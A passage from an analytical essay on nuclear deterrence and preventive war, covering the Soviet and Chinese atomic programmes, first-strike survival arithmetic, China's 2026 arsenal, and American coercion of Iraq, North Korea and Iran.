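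Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the review from February to April 1950. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought the risk of war was "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn. The review produced the National Security Council's *NSC-68* (1950), which predicted that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by the middle of 1954. *NSC-68* still rejected preventive war. It argued that an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, that Soviet armies could still dominate most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It recommended a large military build-up instead.

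American military spending more than tripled by 1953, partly because of the build-up and partly because of the Korean War. Powell describes a separate route to war, in which a state attacks because guarding against a threat indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove it. The United States faced a similar choice and paid for defense instead of attacking.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a way to prevent the shift in power. In June 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all the world's atomic resources under an international authority. The Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviets wanted the bombs banned first. A Soviet promise not to build the bomb was hard to believe without inspections. But under the plan, the Soviet government would have had to open its territory and stop its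 programme while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he did not give it up.

The Soviet Union also did not make other large concessions to secure peace, as the rising state has to do in the worked example. The simplest explanation is that the American government had little to gain from war, because the United States already had most of what it wanted, including influence over Western Europe and Japan. Suppose it was receiving 0.6 of the prize in each period and expected to keep 0.5 after the Soviet Union got the bomb. Peace would then be worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1 even without Soviet concessions, slightly more than the 5 it could get by fighting. The greater losses of a real war in Europe would have weakened the case for fighting further.

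The expectation of keeping 0.5 is reasonable because a few atomic bombs would not let the Soviet Union conquer the United States. They would make a war more destructive for the Americans, but the Soviets would still face a larger American arsenal. A rival's first bomb can therefore be frightening without making the rival strong enough to take much.

### The Berlin blockade

If an atomic monopoly gave its owner great bargaining power, the Soviet Union should have avoided a confrontation or backed down quickly. Avey quotes scholars who would expect this. Brodie thought an atomic monopoly would dissuade the other side from war unless it was directly attacked. The political scientist Robert Pape thought a state with a completely one-sided nuclear advantage was virtually certain to coerce its opponent.

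In 1948, Berlin lay about 100 miles inside the Soviet occupation zone of Germany, but American, British and French troops occupied its western sectors. The three powers were preparing to create a West German state and introduced a new currency in June. Stalin wanted to stop them or, failing that, to push them out of Berlin. On 24 June, Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals that supplied the western sectors, where more than two million people lived.

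Truman decided to hold West Berlin without sending troops to force open the road, and American and British aircraft began flying in food and coal. In July 1948 he also sent bombers to Britain. They were B-29s, the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan. Newspapers connected them with atomic weapons, but these aircraft had not been modified to carry them. The B-29s that had been modified stayed in the United States.

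The blockade continued for another ten months. The airlift supplied the city through the winter, and a Western embargo hurt the economy of the Soviet zone. Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949 without having stopped the creation of West Germany.

The monopoly did not deter the blockade. The bombers probably did not compel Stalin to end it either, since he held out for so long after they arrived. The success of the airlift better explains his decision, because it removed the pressure the blockade was meant to create.

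The monopoly may have limited what Stalin was willing to do during the Berlin blockade. Soviet forces could easily have captured West Berlin, but they left its small garrisons alone. They harassed the airlift's transport aircraft without trying to shoot them down systematically. This fits Avey's argument that a non-nuclear state with a powerful army has to be especially careful. The blockade let Stalin apply pressure without firing on anyone, but once the airlift began, he had to choose between attacking unarmed planes and letting the supplies through.

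But an attack on the garrisons would also have meant war with the United States, whose industry had just helped win a world war. Stalin would have had reason to avoid that even if the Americans had had no atomic bombs. The American government was also cautious, and rejected a proposal from General Lucius Clay, its commander in Germany, to send an armed convoy to Berlin. Each side tried to leave the other to decide whether to start shooting.

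Statistical studies have reached different conclusions about how much such an advantage is worth. As Avey reports, Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal find that nuclear states tend to win crises against non-nuclear ones, and to do so quickly. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser find that nuclear weapons help a state defend itself but do little to help it compel others. The outcome in Berlin fits the second view better. The United States kept its position in the city, but it took almost a year to restore access by land, and the Soviet Union kept control of its own zone and the rest of Eastern Europe.

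American officials nevertheless believed that their show of force had worked. In July 1950, soon after the Korean War began, Truman sent more B-29s to Britain.

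## China's small nuclear force facing the United States since 1964

When China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, the United States had nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons and at least ten times China's economic output per person. China had no missile that could reach the American mainland until 1981, and it had only about 20 for the next two decades. Yet the United States has never attacked China's nuclear forces. This history is evidence about how few weapons a state needs to deter a far stronger one, although the weapons may have had little to do with American restraint for much of the period.

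### American plans to stop the first bomb

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. According to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), he knew that he could not easily offset America's nuclear strength, but thought even a few weapons would raise China's international standing. In a State Department study of October 1963, quoted by the National Security Archive, American officials credited a Chinese nuclear force with "direct military value" as a deterrent to attacks on China's territory.

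President Kennedy considered preventing the Chinese bomb much more seriously than Truman had considered preventing the Soviet one. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy feared a nuclear China would make the world situation "intolerable". William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear plants.

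In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to coerce China, including sabotage, a blockade, an invasion by the Chinese Nationalists (who had ruled Taiwan since losing the civil war in 1949), conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, called the use of open military force "unrealistic" because China might retaliate, and might not keep to a test ban it had signed under pressure. The Chiefs thought air strikes would work much better with Soviet cooperation, which could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese retreat.

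Kennedy hoped the Soviet Union would cooperate because it had quarrelled with China and stopped helping its nuclear programme. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that having the bomb would make China "more restrained". In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of the Nationalist leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy doubted that planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach a plant so far inland without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing. It required many flights, which is probably why they also suggested looking into a nuclear attack.

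Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia. He judged China very unlikely to use a nuclear weapon first unless it came under serious attack, because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the judgement that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry."

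In April 1964, Johnson completed a second study on the merits of an attack. He wrote that the United States might not know about every important plant. Destroying the known ones would delay China by perhaps four or five years, by which time it would probably have rebuilt underground and strengthened its air defences. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia, and an unprovoked attack would harm the United States diplomatically. Johnson preferred to reserve the option in case China openly attacked a neighbour.

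On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test happen rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". Ten days later Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador once more, but the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. It is unclear how much Robert Johnson's work affected the decision, and the title of The Diplomat's article probably overstates its influence. The president received a short summary, but Burr and Richelson could not establish that he saw the full study of an attack. He was also weeks away from an election in which he was running as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam.

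Powell's account of preventive war gives little reason to expect an attack on China, because a few bombs would not have let China take much that the United States held. Schub's argument that very dominant states are tempted to prevent even small shifts in power may help explain why Kennedy was more interested in attacking than Truman, who faced a much stronger opponent. Chinese nuclear weapons cannot explain why the United States held back in September 1964, because China did not have any yet. But China could have retaliated by intervening in Vietnam or attacking Taiwan, and its army had driven American forces out of North Korea in 1950.

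Robert Johnson was right to worry about unknown targets. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as every other nuclear power's had. They misidentified a plant at Baotou as a plutonium reactor and thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was far behind schedule. In fact, Lanzhou had been producing weapons-grade uranium since January 1964, so a raid on Baotou alone would have left the source of the bomb untouched. The Americans discovered their mistake only after the test, when they found uranium in the debris.

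### The Soviet threat of 1969

In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 of them. The Soviet Union reinforced the frontier, and the two sides fought again in August. That month a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear plants. American officials had raised the same idea with the Soviets in 1963.

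China had a few dozen nuclear weapons by then, but no missile that could reach Moscow, so it could threaten only Soviet cities and bases nearer the border. In September the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport, and border talks began in October.

The Soviet threat seems to have helped compel China to negotiate, although China kept its nuclear weapons and its territorial claims. It is less clear whether China's weapons deterred a Soviet strike. Burr and Richelson leave open whether the Soviet government intended one. If it did, it also had to consider the danger of a long war against a huge Chinese army and the likely American reaction. The Soviet Union's enormous nuclear superiority had not prevented the original ambush. Like Egypt four years later, China had fought a stronger nuclear power over a small piece of disputed land, where a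 nuclear reply was hard to justify.

### The arithmetic of survival

A counterforce strike aims to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them. First-strike uncertainty is the attacker's doubt that such a strike would destroy every weapon able to hit back. A state that relies on this doubt for deterrence lacks an assured second-strike capability because it cannot count on being able to retaliate. It only needs the attacker to be unsure of escaping retaliation.

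Suppose the weaker state has 100 missile launchers, and the attacker has a 0.95 chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, five launchers survive. If the result for each launcher is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6 per cent. The chance of complete success rises very quickly as the attacker approaches perfection, and falls again if the weaker state builds more launchers:

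| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 400 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 2% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 67% |

Whether a 90 per cent chance of success is good enough depends on what the attacker stands to lose. If losing even one city would be 20 times as bad as a perfect strike would be good, the attacker needs a chance of success above 20/21, or about 95 per cent. The weaker state can then deter an attack that would most likely destroy its entire force.

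This reasoning works best in peacetime, when the attacker can leave things as they are. If its leaders believe that a nuclear war is about to start anyway, they will compare facing five surviving launchers with facing all 100, and a strike might look like the less terrible choice.

A surviving launcher must still receive its orders, and its missile must get past any defences. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, each carrying one missile. If it can also stop half of the missiles launched at it, the chance that none gets through rises from 0.6 per cent to 8 per cent. A missile defence that would be useless against 100 missiles can therefore matter a good deal against the handful left after a first strike. This is one reason why China objects to American missile defences, even though the United States says it designed them against smaller forces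 such as North Korea's.

Assuming that each launcher's survival is independent of the others' hides the largest risks on both sides, because a single shared failure can spare many launchers at once. Suppose the attacker normally has a 0.999 chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the defender has found a way to fool the attacker's sensors, which cuts the figure to 0.6. The overall chance of destroying them all falls only from 90 to 81 per cent, but one time in ten, about 40 launchers survive instead of one or none.

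A breakthrough in tracking that exposes all the launchers at once makes a perfect strike more likely. Suppose the defender has 100 launchers and believes that each has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is then about 0.6 per cent. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the attacker has secretly learned to track the launchers, raising each one's chance of destruction to 99.9 per cent, the overall chance that none survives rises to nearly 10 per cent.

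The American assumption about plutonium in 1964 was a shared error of this kind. It distorted the estimates for several plants at once, and better bombers would not have corrected it.

### Models of a first strike

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press simulated an American surprise attack on Russia in *The End of MAD?* (2006), whose title refers to mutual assured destruction. They assumed a peacetime attack, when most Russian submarines were in port and most mobile missiles were in their garrisons, and that Russia did not detect it in time to launch. The simulated strike destroyed all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces, even when they assumed that American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than expected or only 70 per cent reliable.

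Lieber and Press did not claim that a real attack was likely or that it would certainly succeed. Their result depends heavily on surprise, but the United States would be most tempted to attack in a crisis, when Russia could send submarines to sea, disperse its mobile missiles and prepare to launch on warning. China looked even more vulnerable than Russia. Lieber and Press counted 18 Chinese intercontinental missiles, all at fixed sites, with their fuel and warheads stored separately.

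*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) argued that better accuracy and sensors were making nuclear forces everywhere easier to destroy. It estimated that a warhead on an American land-based missile had a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo (an underground launch tube built to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion) in 1985, and a 74 per cent chance in 2017. For submarine missiles, the chance rose from 9 to 80 per cent. If an attacker fired two warheads at each of 200 silos and every shot was independent, about 42 silos would survive the land-based missiles of 1985, and about 8 would survive the submarine missiles of 2017.

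In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to simulate a Soviet first strike on China in the 1980s and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010. In these cases China's force was not very survivable, and China could not count on being able to retaliate. Wu concluded that China's deterrent had depended on its opponents' doubts about whether they could destroy every weapon.

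Wu's result agrees with the technical side of Lieber and Press's argument, but Wu concludes that a low expected number of surviving Chinese missiles does not by itself mean that deterrence has failed. An American president considering an attack in 2000 would have had to trust that the intelligence agencies had found every Chinese missile and that an untried plan would work. Avery Goldstein made a broader version of this argument in *Deterrence and Security in the 21st Century* (2000), which also covers Britain and France. He thinks that second-ranking powers can deter a superpower without being certain to retaliate, as long as the superpower cannot rule out retaliation.

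Bundy, who had favoured action against China's programme, took a similar view in 1969, after leaving the government. He wrote that leaders would recognise in advance that a decision costing them even one city was a catastrophic blunder. George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, had raised the same point in 1964 to argue that Robert Johnson had underestimated the Chinese bomb. He thought the United States would suffer far more than China from losing two or three of its largest cities.

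The historical record is a poor test of these arguments. From the early 1970s until the end of the Cold War, the United States and China cooperated against the Soviet Union, so neither had much reason to attack the other. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. China's roughly 20 intercontinental missiles did not stop the United States from sending two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The United States did not attack China, but China had not attacked Taiwan either, so the crisis shows little about what the intercontinental missiles could deter.

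### China's force in 2026

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimate that China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. The United States had about 3,700 in its military stockpile, of which 1,770 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. China had perhaps 34 warheads on its missiles and kept the rest in storage. It could deliver them in several ways:

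| Type of weapon | Launchers | Warheads assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Older DF-5 silo missiles | 23 | 71 |
| New DF-31B silo missiles | 320 | 150 |
| Mobile intercontinental missiles | 132 | 188 |
| DF-26 mobile regional missiles | 300 | 100 |
| Submarine missiles | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads not yet assigned to a launcher | – | 19 |

China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. Most of them are new silos in three large fields. The US Department of Defense reported in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into these silos, but there is no public evidence that the missiles carry nuclear warheads.

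Silos are easy to find, but they help protect missiles by making an attacker use many warheads. Firing two at each of the 320 new silos would take 640 warheads, nearly half of the 1,370 or so that the United States has deployed on ballistic missiles. If the attacker cannot tell which silos hold armed missiles, it has to hit the empty ones as well. If each shot has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, the figure Lieber and Press use, about 6 of the 150 warheads assigned to the fields would survive on average. The United States has some 40 interceptors for long-range missiles, so China could not be confident that these few surviving warheads would get through.

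Some of the mobile missiles and submarines would also survive. China has six submarines that carry ballistic missiles, and American officials believe that at least one is on patrol almost all the time. They have said privately that the submarine on patrol may carry nuclear warheads. For decades China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which made an accidental or unauthorised launch less likely but gave an attacker more time to destroy the force on the ground.

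China is also building a system that would let it launch its missiles before an incoming attack lands, a practice known as launch on warning. The Department of Defense says China has at least three early-warning satellites. They can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground radars can probably then confirm the warning. If the system works, an attacker can no longer assume that missiles in known silos will still be in them when its warheads land.

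Launch on warning creates a new risk that China could launch nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and reaffirmed the promise in November 2025. Launching while an enemy's missiles are in the air would arguably be consistent with that promise, but launching because of a false alarm would break it. Requiring both satellites and radars to detect an attack reduces this risk, as it does in the United States and Russia, but leaves very little time to decide.

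### Why China is building more

One explanation is that China no longer trusts a small force to survive an attack. A few hidden missiles might be enough when an attacker's maps and aim are poor, but they offer less protection against accurate warheads, better sensors and missile defences. Kristensen and Korda write that nuclear states modernise their arsenals perhaps mainly to secure a second-strike capability. In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023), Henrik Hiim, M. Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan trace much of the change in China's nuclear posture to its view of American nuclear and conventional forces. Al Bayan, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Chinese military researchers now also fear that American AI could help find and destroy the missiles.

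A second explanation is that China wants to be able to fight a conventional war over Taiwan with less fear that the United States would threaten or use nuclear weapons to avoid losing. For that, China would want missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate, so the silos and submarines fit both explanations. The 100 warheads assigned to DF-26 missiles fit the second one better, because the missiles can reach American bases in Asia and the western Pacific but not the American mainland.

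Tong Zhao puts more emphasis on politics in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024). He argues that Chinese leaders expect a larger arsenal to make the United States respect China's power and accept its rise, even without a detailed theory of how the extra weapons would be used. This would help explain why the build-up has been so large and why the government has said so little about its military purpose. Mao similarly believed in 1955 that a few bombs would bring prestige.

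Fear that its weapons would not survive an attack probably explains the form of China's build-up better than the alternatives do. Early-warning satellites, submarine patrols and hundreds of separate silos all make a disarming strike harder. China also does not seem to have put multiple warheads on the missiles in the new fields, although it has had the technology since the 1980s. A government planning a first strike would want those extra warheads, because each missile could then attack several American silos. But this evidence is a weaker guide to how large China wants its force to be. A state that feared only for the survival of its weapons could stop building once enough of them were safe, whereas one that also wanted status or freedom to act over Taiwan might continue.

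## The United States against Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The United States and China cooperated for much of the period after 1970, so it is hard to say what China's few missiles deterred. Iraq, North Korea and Iran are a better test of deterrence because the United States had serious quarrels with all three. It would very probably have won a full-scale conventional war against any of them, but some could have done far more harm in return than others.

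| Crisis | Main American demand | Main harm the weaker side could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1990–1991 | Leave Kuwait | Casualties in a ground war, chemical weapons, missiles on Israel and Saudi Arabia | War, and the loss of Kuwait |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Prove disarmament, then replace Saddam Hussein | Casualties in a ground war | Invasion and overthrow |
| North Korea, 1993–1994 | Stop producing plutonium | Artillery fire on Seoul | A negotiated freeze |
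| North Korea, 2017 | Give up nuclear weapons | Artillery and nuclear missiles | No war and no disarmament |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | Accept limits on its nuclear programme | Missiles, partner forces, closing the Strait of Hormuz | Two wars, the second unsettled in December 2026 |

### Why Iraq did not give way

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and annexed it. The United Nations Security Council gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave, and the United States sent more than 500,000 troops to the region. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, kept his army in Kuwait anyway. After five weeks of bombing, the American-led coalition drove it out in a 100-hour ground war. About 150 Americans died in combat. Iraq fired some 40 missiles at Israel to draw it into the war and split the coalition's Arab members from the rest, but Israel stayed out.

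Saddam knew that the United States had better weapons, but he seems to have doubted its willingness to lose soldiers. According to the Iraqi transcript of a meeting in July 1990, he told the American ambassador that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. Iraq had recently lost far more than that in eight years of war with Iran.

Weak states may also resist in order to discourage further demands, as Fearon noted. The political scientist Todd Sechser examines this motive in *Goliath's Curse* (2010). Suppose the target would lose 0.4 by fighting and the challenger demands something worth 0.3. The target does better to comply if it expects no further demands. If it expects an even chance of another demand for 0.3, its average loss from complying is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, so it does better to fight, provided that fighting prevents the second demand. The challenger could still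 avoid a war by asking for only 0.2, which would reduce the average loss from complying to 0.35, or by offering something in exchange. Sechser argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate the target's fear of further demands, so they demand too much and offer too little. His main example is Finland's refusal of Stalin's terms in 1939.

His *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) covers 210 cases in which a state explicitly demanded a change and threatened force. The target fully complied in 41 per cent of them. Challengers that spent less on their forces than the target succeeded 60 per cent of the time, those that spent more succeeded 36 per cent of the time, and those with a nuclear advantage did even worse. Moving troops or ships to back up the threat seemed to help, since threats succeeded half the time with such a demonstration and one time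 in eight without it.

These figures do not prove that strength makes threats less effective. A strong state often gets its way without an explicit threat, so the threats on record involve unusually stubborn targets. A weak state has little reason to threaten a stronger one unless it expects to succeed. Sechser offers the comparisons only as a first look at the data.

The main rival explanation is that strong states demand too much. Phil Haun argues in *Coercion, Survival, and War* that coercion often fails because policymakers back severe demands with inadequate threats. Leaders who would lose power or their lives by complying may prefer even a small chance of surviving a war.

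Both arguments fit Iraq, at different times. In 1990 the United States demanded only that Iraq give up Kuwait, which it had just seized, although a humiliating retreat might have endangered Saddam at home. After the war the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and made this a condition for ending the ban on its oil exports. But President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want sanctions lifted while Saddam was in power, and in 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy. Iraq therefore had good reason to think that disarming would not satisfy the United States. On 17 March 2003 President George W. Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country. Haun's explanation fits this ultimatum better than Sechser's, because a reputation for toughness would be of no use to Saddam once he had lost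 power.

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain thinks American threats fail because volunteer soldiers, contractors, drones, precise bombing and borrowed money let the United States use force with too little sacrifice. In *Cheap Threats Has Arrived* (2016), which introduces her book *Cheap Threats*, she reports that weak states still defy the United States even though it has always carried out its compellent threats. She argues that when bombing requires little sacrifice, even a government that barely cares about a dispute can threaten it, so the threat reveals little about determination. The target may then expect only a few air strikes, as Saddam did in 1991 and 2003 according to her case studies.

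Sechser disputes this in a review, *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*. Pfundstein Chamberlain finds that American threats succeeded 55 per cent of the time during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards, but she has only 19 cases, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Sechser thinks she wrongly counts three Cold War cases as successes. If they are counted as failures, the Cold War rate falls to 27 per cent. He also asks why a target would doubt American staying power if war were really such a light burden for the United States. He thinks the long ground war needed to defeat a stubborn opponent is still a very heavy burden, and that opponents can see the United States wants to avoid one.

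The 1991 case supports Sechser on this point. Sending half a million soldiers to the desert was expensive and hard to mistake for a bluff, but Saddam did not leave Kuwait. He seems to have misjudged how many casualties he could inflict.

### A war over weapons that Iraq did not have

Saddam let United Nations inspectors return in late 2002. They found no nuclear weapons programme, but the United States invaded on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad three weeks later. Iraq turned out to have no active programmes for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

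Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain in *Known Unknowns* (2014) how a government can rationally start such a war. In the model of preventive war that Powell used, power shifts without anyone choosing it, as when one economy outgrows another, but a state has to decide to build a bomb. If its rival could see everything, the state would not start building, because the rival would attack before the bomb was ready. The danger of war comes from programmes that the rival might miss.

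Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its opponent is secretly building a bomb, and that the bomb would do it 1 unit of harm. Its expected loss from waiting is 0.2 units. If a preventive war would certainly end the danger and do it only 0.1 units of harm, the government attacks, and four times out of five it finds that there was no bomb programme. If the war would do it 0.8 units of harm and the bomb only 0.3, the government does better not to attack even when it is certain that the programme exists.

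In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), Debs and Monteiro apply this reasoning to Iraq and North Korea. American officials expected to defeat Iraq easily because they had done so in 1991. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made them less confident that their intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time, and more afraid of what an Iraqi nuclear weapon might lead to. North Korea had a real nuclear programme, but a war there would have been far more destructive. A North Korean nuclear weapon would also have changed less, since the United States already had few good military options there.

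David Lake, another political scientist, replies in the same exchange that the model leaves out the most important mistakes. Saddam could have shown that he had disarmed, but he was deliberately vague because he also wanted to frighten Iran and potential rebels at home. Lake thinks the Bush administration was wrongly convinced, rather than uncertain, that Iraq was developing the weapons. The administration also failed to consider what governing Iraq would cost. Debs and Monteiro answer that officials were not certain either way, and that neither Saddam's wish to frighten others nor American misperceptions were necessary for the war.

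Lake's argument about costs is the stronger one. In the example, the government attacks because it expects the war to cost 0.1. An insurgency killed most of the nearly 4,500 Americans who died in Iraq by the end of 2011, along with far more Iraqis. Iraq could do the United States serious harm, but this did not deter American leaders because they did not foresee it.

The American threats may also have been insincere. *Why did the United States invade Iraq* (2023), a review of two decades of scholarship, reports that historians still disagree about this. Some think the diplomacy of late 2002 was a real attempt to avoid war, and others think it was meant to justify a decision Bush had made earlier that year. If the second group is right, complete openness might not have saved Saddam.

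### One superpower and its small wars

Monteiro suspects that wars like those against Iraq are typical of a world with only one great power. He calculates in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War, fighting over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Great powers spent 59 per cent of their time at war in that period, compared with 16 per cent during the Cold War and 18 per cent between 1816 and 1945.

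During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower could turn to the other for protection. After 1990, a state in dispute with the United States had no comparable protector. It could give way or try to arm itself well enough to be safe. Monteiro argues that such states cannot be sure the superpower will be content with things as they are, so some arm. The superpower sees this as a challenge and may attack before they succeed, even if it only wants to preserve the existing order.

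William Wohlforth objects in *Article Review 17* (2012) that the years after 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern system of states began, by almost any measure of the number of wars or war deaths. With only one great power left to count, Monteiro's 59 per cent mostly reflects two long American campaigns, in Iraq and Afghanistan. Monteiro replies that he meant only to show which kinds of war a single superpower encourages, not to compare systems.

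Monteiro's Cold War figure is also lower because it averages the United States with the Soviet Union, which fought less often by this count. By the usual dates for the Korean and Vietnam wars, the United States alone was at war in 13 of the 44 years from 1946 to 1989, or about 30 per cent. The rise to 59 per cent is still large, but much of it comes from two long wars against insurgents after the original governments had fallen. His theory is about why wars between states begin, so it does not explain why these two lasted so long.

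The more useful part of his argument distinguishes weak states that can deter the superpower from those that cannot. He puts North Korea in the first group, alongside much larger countries such as Russia and China, because it has nuclear weapons. But the United States was reluctant to attack North Korea long before it had them.

### North Korea before and after the bomb

In 1968 North Korea seized an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, and held its crew for 11 months. The next year it shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. The United States did not retaliate militarily for either. At the time, North Korea was allied with the Soviet Union and China, and the United States was fighting in Vietnam.

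By 1994 the Soviet Union had collapsed and North Korea was much more isolated. International inspectors had found signs that it was hiding plutonium. That spring it began unloading spent fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, and the fuel contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. The Pentagon prepared a plan to destroy the site from the air. William Perry, the secretary of defense, thought the strike would work but would probably start a general war.

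Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the North Korean border. North Korea had thousands of guns and rocket launchers nearby, and in March 1994 one of its negotiators threatened to turn the city into a "sea of fire". In May, American commanders told President Clinton that the first three months of a war could bring 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties. They also expected enormous civilian losses. The United States and South Korea would almost certainly have won, but even a successful raid on one reactor could have started a war with losses on this scale.

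The American government was still considering sanctions and reinforcements in June 1994 when former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang and obtained an offer to freeze the nuclear programme. Under the Agreed Framework of that October, North Korea stopped operating its plutonium plants. In return, the United States promised fuel oil, help with two new reactors and a formal assurance that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

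American intelligence suspected that North Korea already had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. But the casualty estimates were for a conventional war, so North Korea's artillery and the army behind it were the main deterrent. The guns may have been less destructive than people feared, because most of them could not reach Seoul and those that could would have come under attack once they fired. Still, an American president could not count on destroying them before they killed many people in South Korea, an ally whose government opposed a strike.

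The agreement collapsed after October 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, while the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in January 2025 that North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads and had enough nuclear material for up to 40 more.

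North Korea's missiles also came to threaten the United States itself. It tested two intercontinental missiles in July 2017. On 8 August, President Trump warned that further threats would bring "fire and fury like the world has never seen". North Korea responded with a plan to fire four missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with a large air base, but its leader, Kim Jong Un, put the plan on hold. In September North Korea carried out its largest nuclear test, and in November it tested a missile that could probably reach anywhere in the United States with a light enough warhead. Some American officials reportedly favoured a limited strike to show resolve.

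Trump met Kim in Singapore in June 2018 and suspended large military exercises with South Korea. Their next summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, failed because they could not agree on how much of its nuclear programme North Korea should give up in exchange for an end to the main sanctions. The United States had neither attacked North Korea nor compelled it to disarm, and North Korea had not got the sanctions lifted.

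Artillery alone had made a strike on North Korea unattractive in 1994, so nuclear weapons may not have been what prevented a war in 2017. Their clearest effect is to discourage attempts to overthrow the government. An army that can only shell Seoul may lose its guns after a few days of fighting, and a determined opponent could then march on Pyongyang. But a government with dozens of nuclear warheads could destroy Seoul or Tokyo at any point before it fell. Anyone planning to overthrow it would need to be almost certain of finding every weapon, as with China's small force.

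A small arsenal in a country that fears a sudden attack also creates new dangers. A North Korean law of September 2022 provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the system that commands the country's nuclear forces. This makes killing Kim at the start of a war less attractive. But a false report of such an attack, or a conventional strike that accidentally cut his communications, could start a nuclear war.

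### Iran's missiles and partners

Iran tried to deter attacks without building a nuclear weapon. It had the largest ballistic missile force in the Middle East. It also supplied weapons to groups that could attack its enemies from outside Iran, including Hezbollah in Lebanon, the Houthis in Yemen and militias in Iraq. Its coast runs along the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passed.

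Iran had also moved close to being able to build a nuclear weapon. Under a 2015 agreement, it limited uranium enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. American intelligence had reported in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

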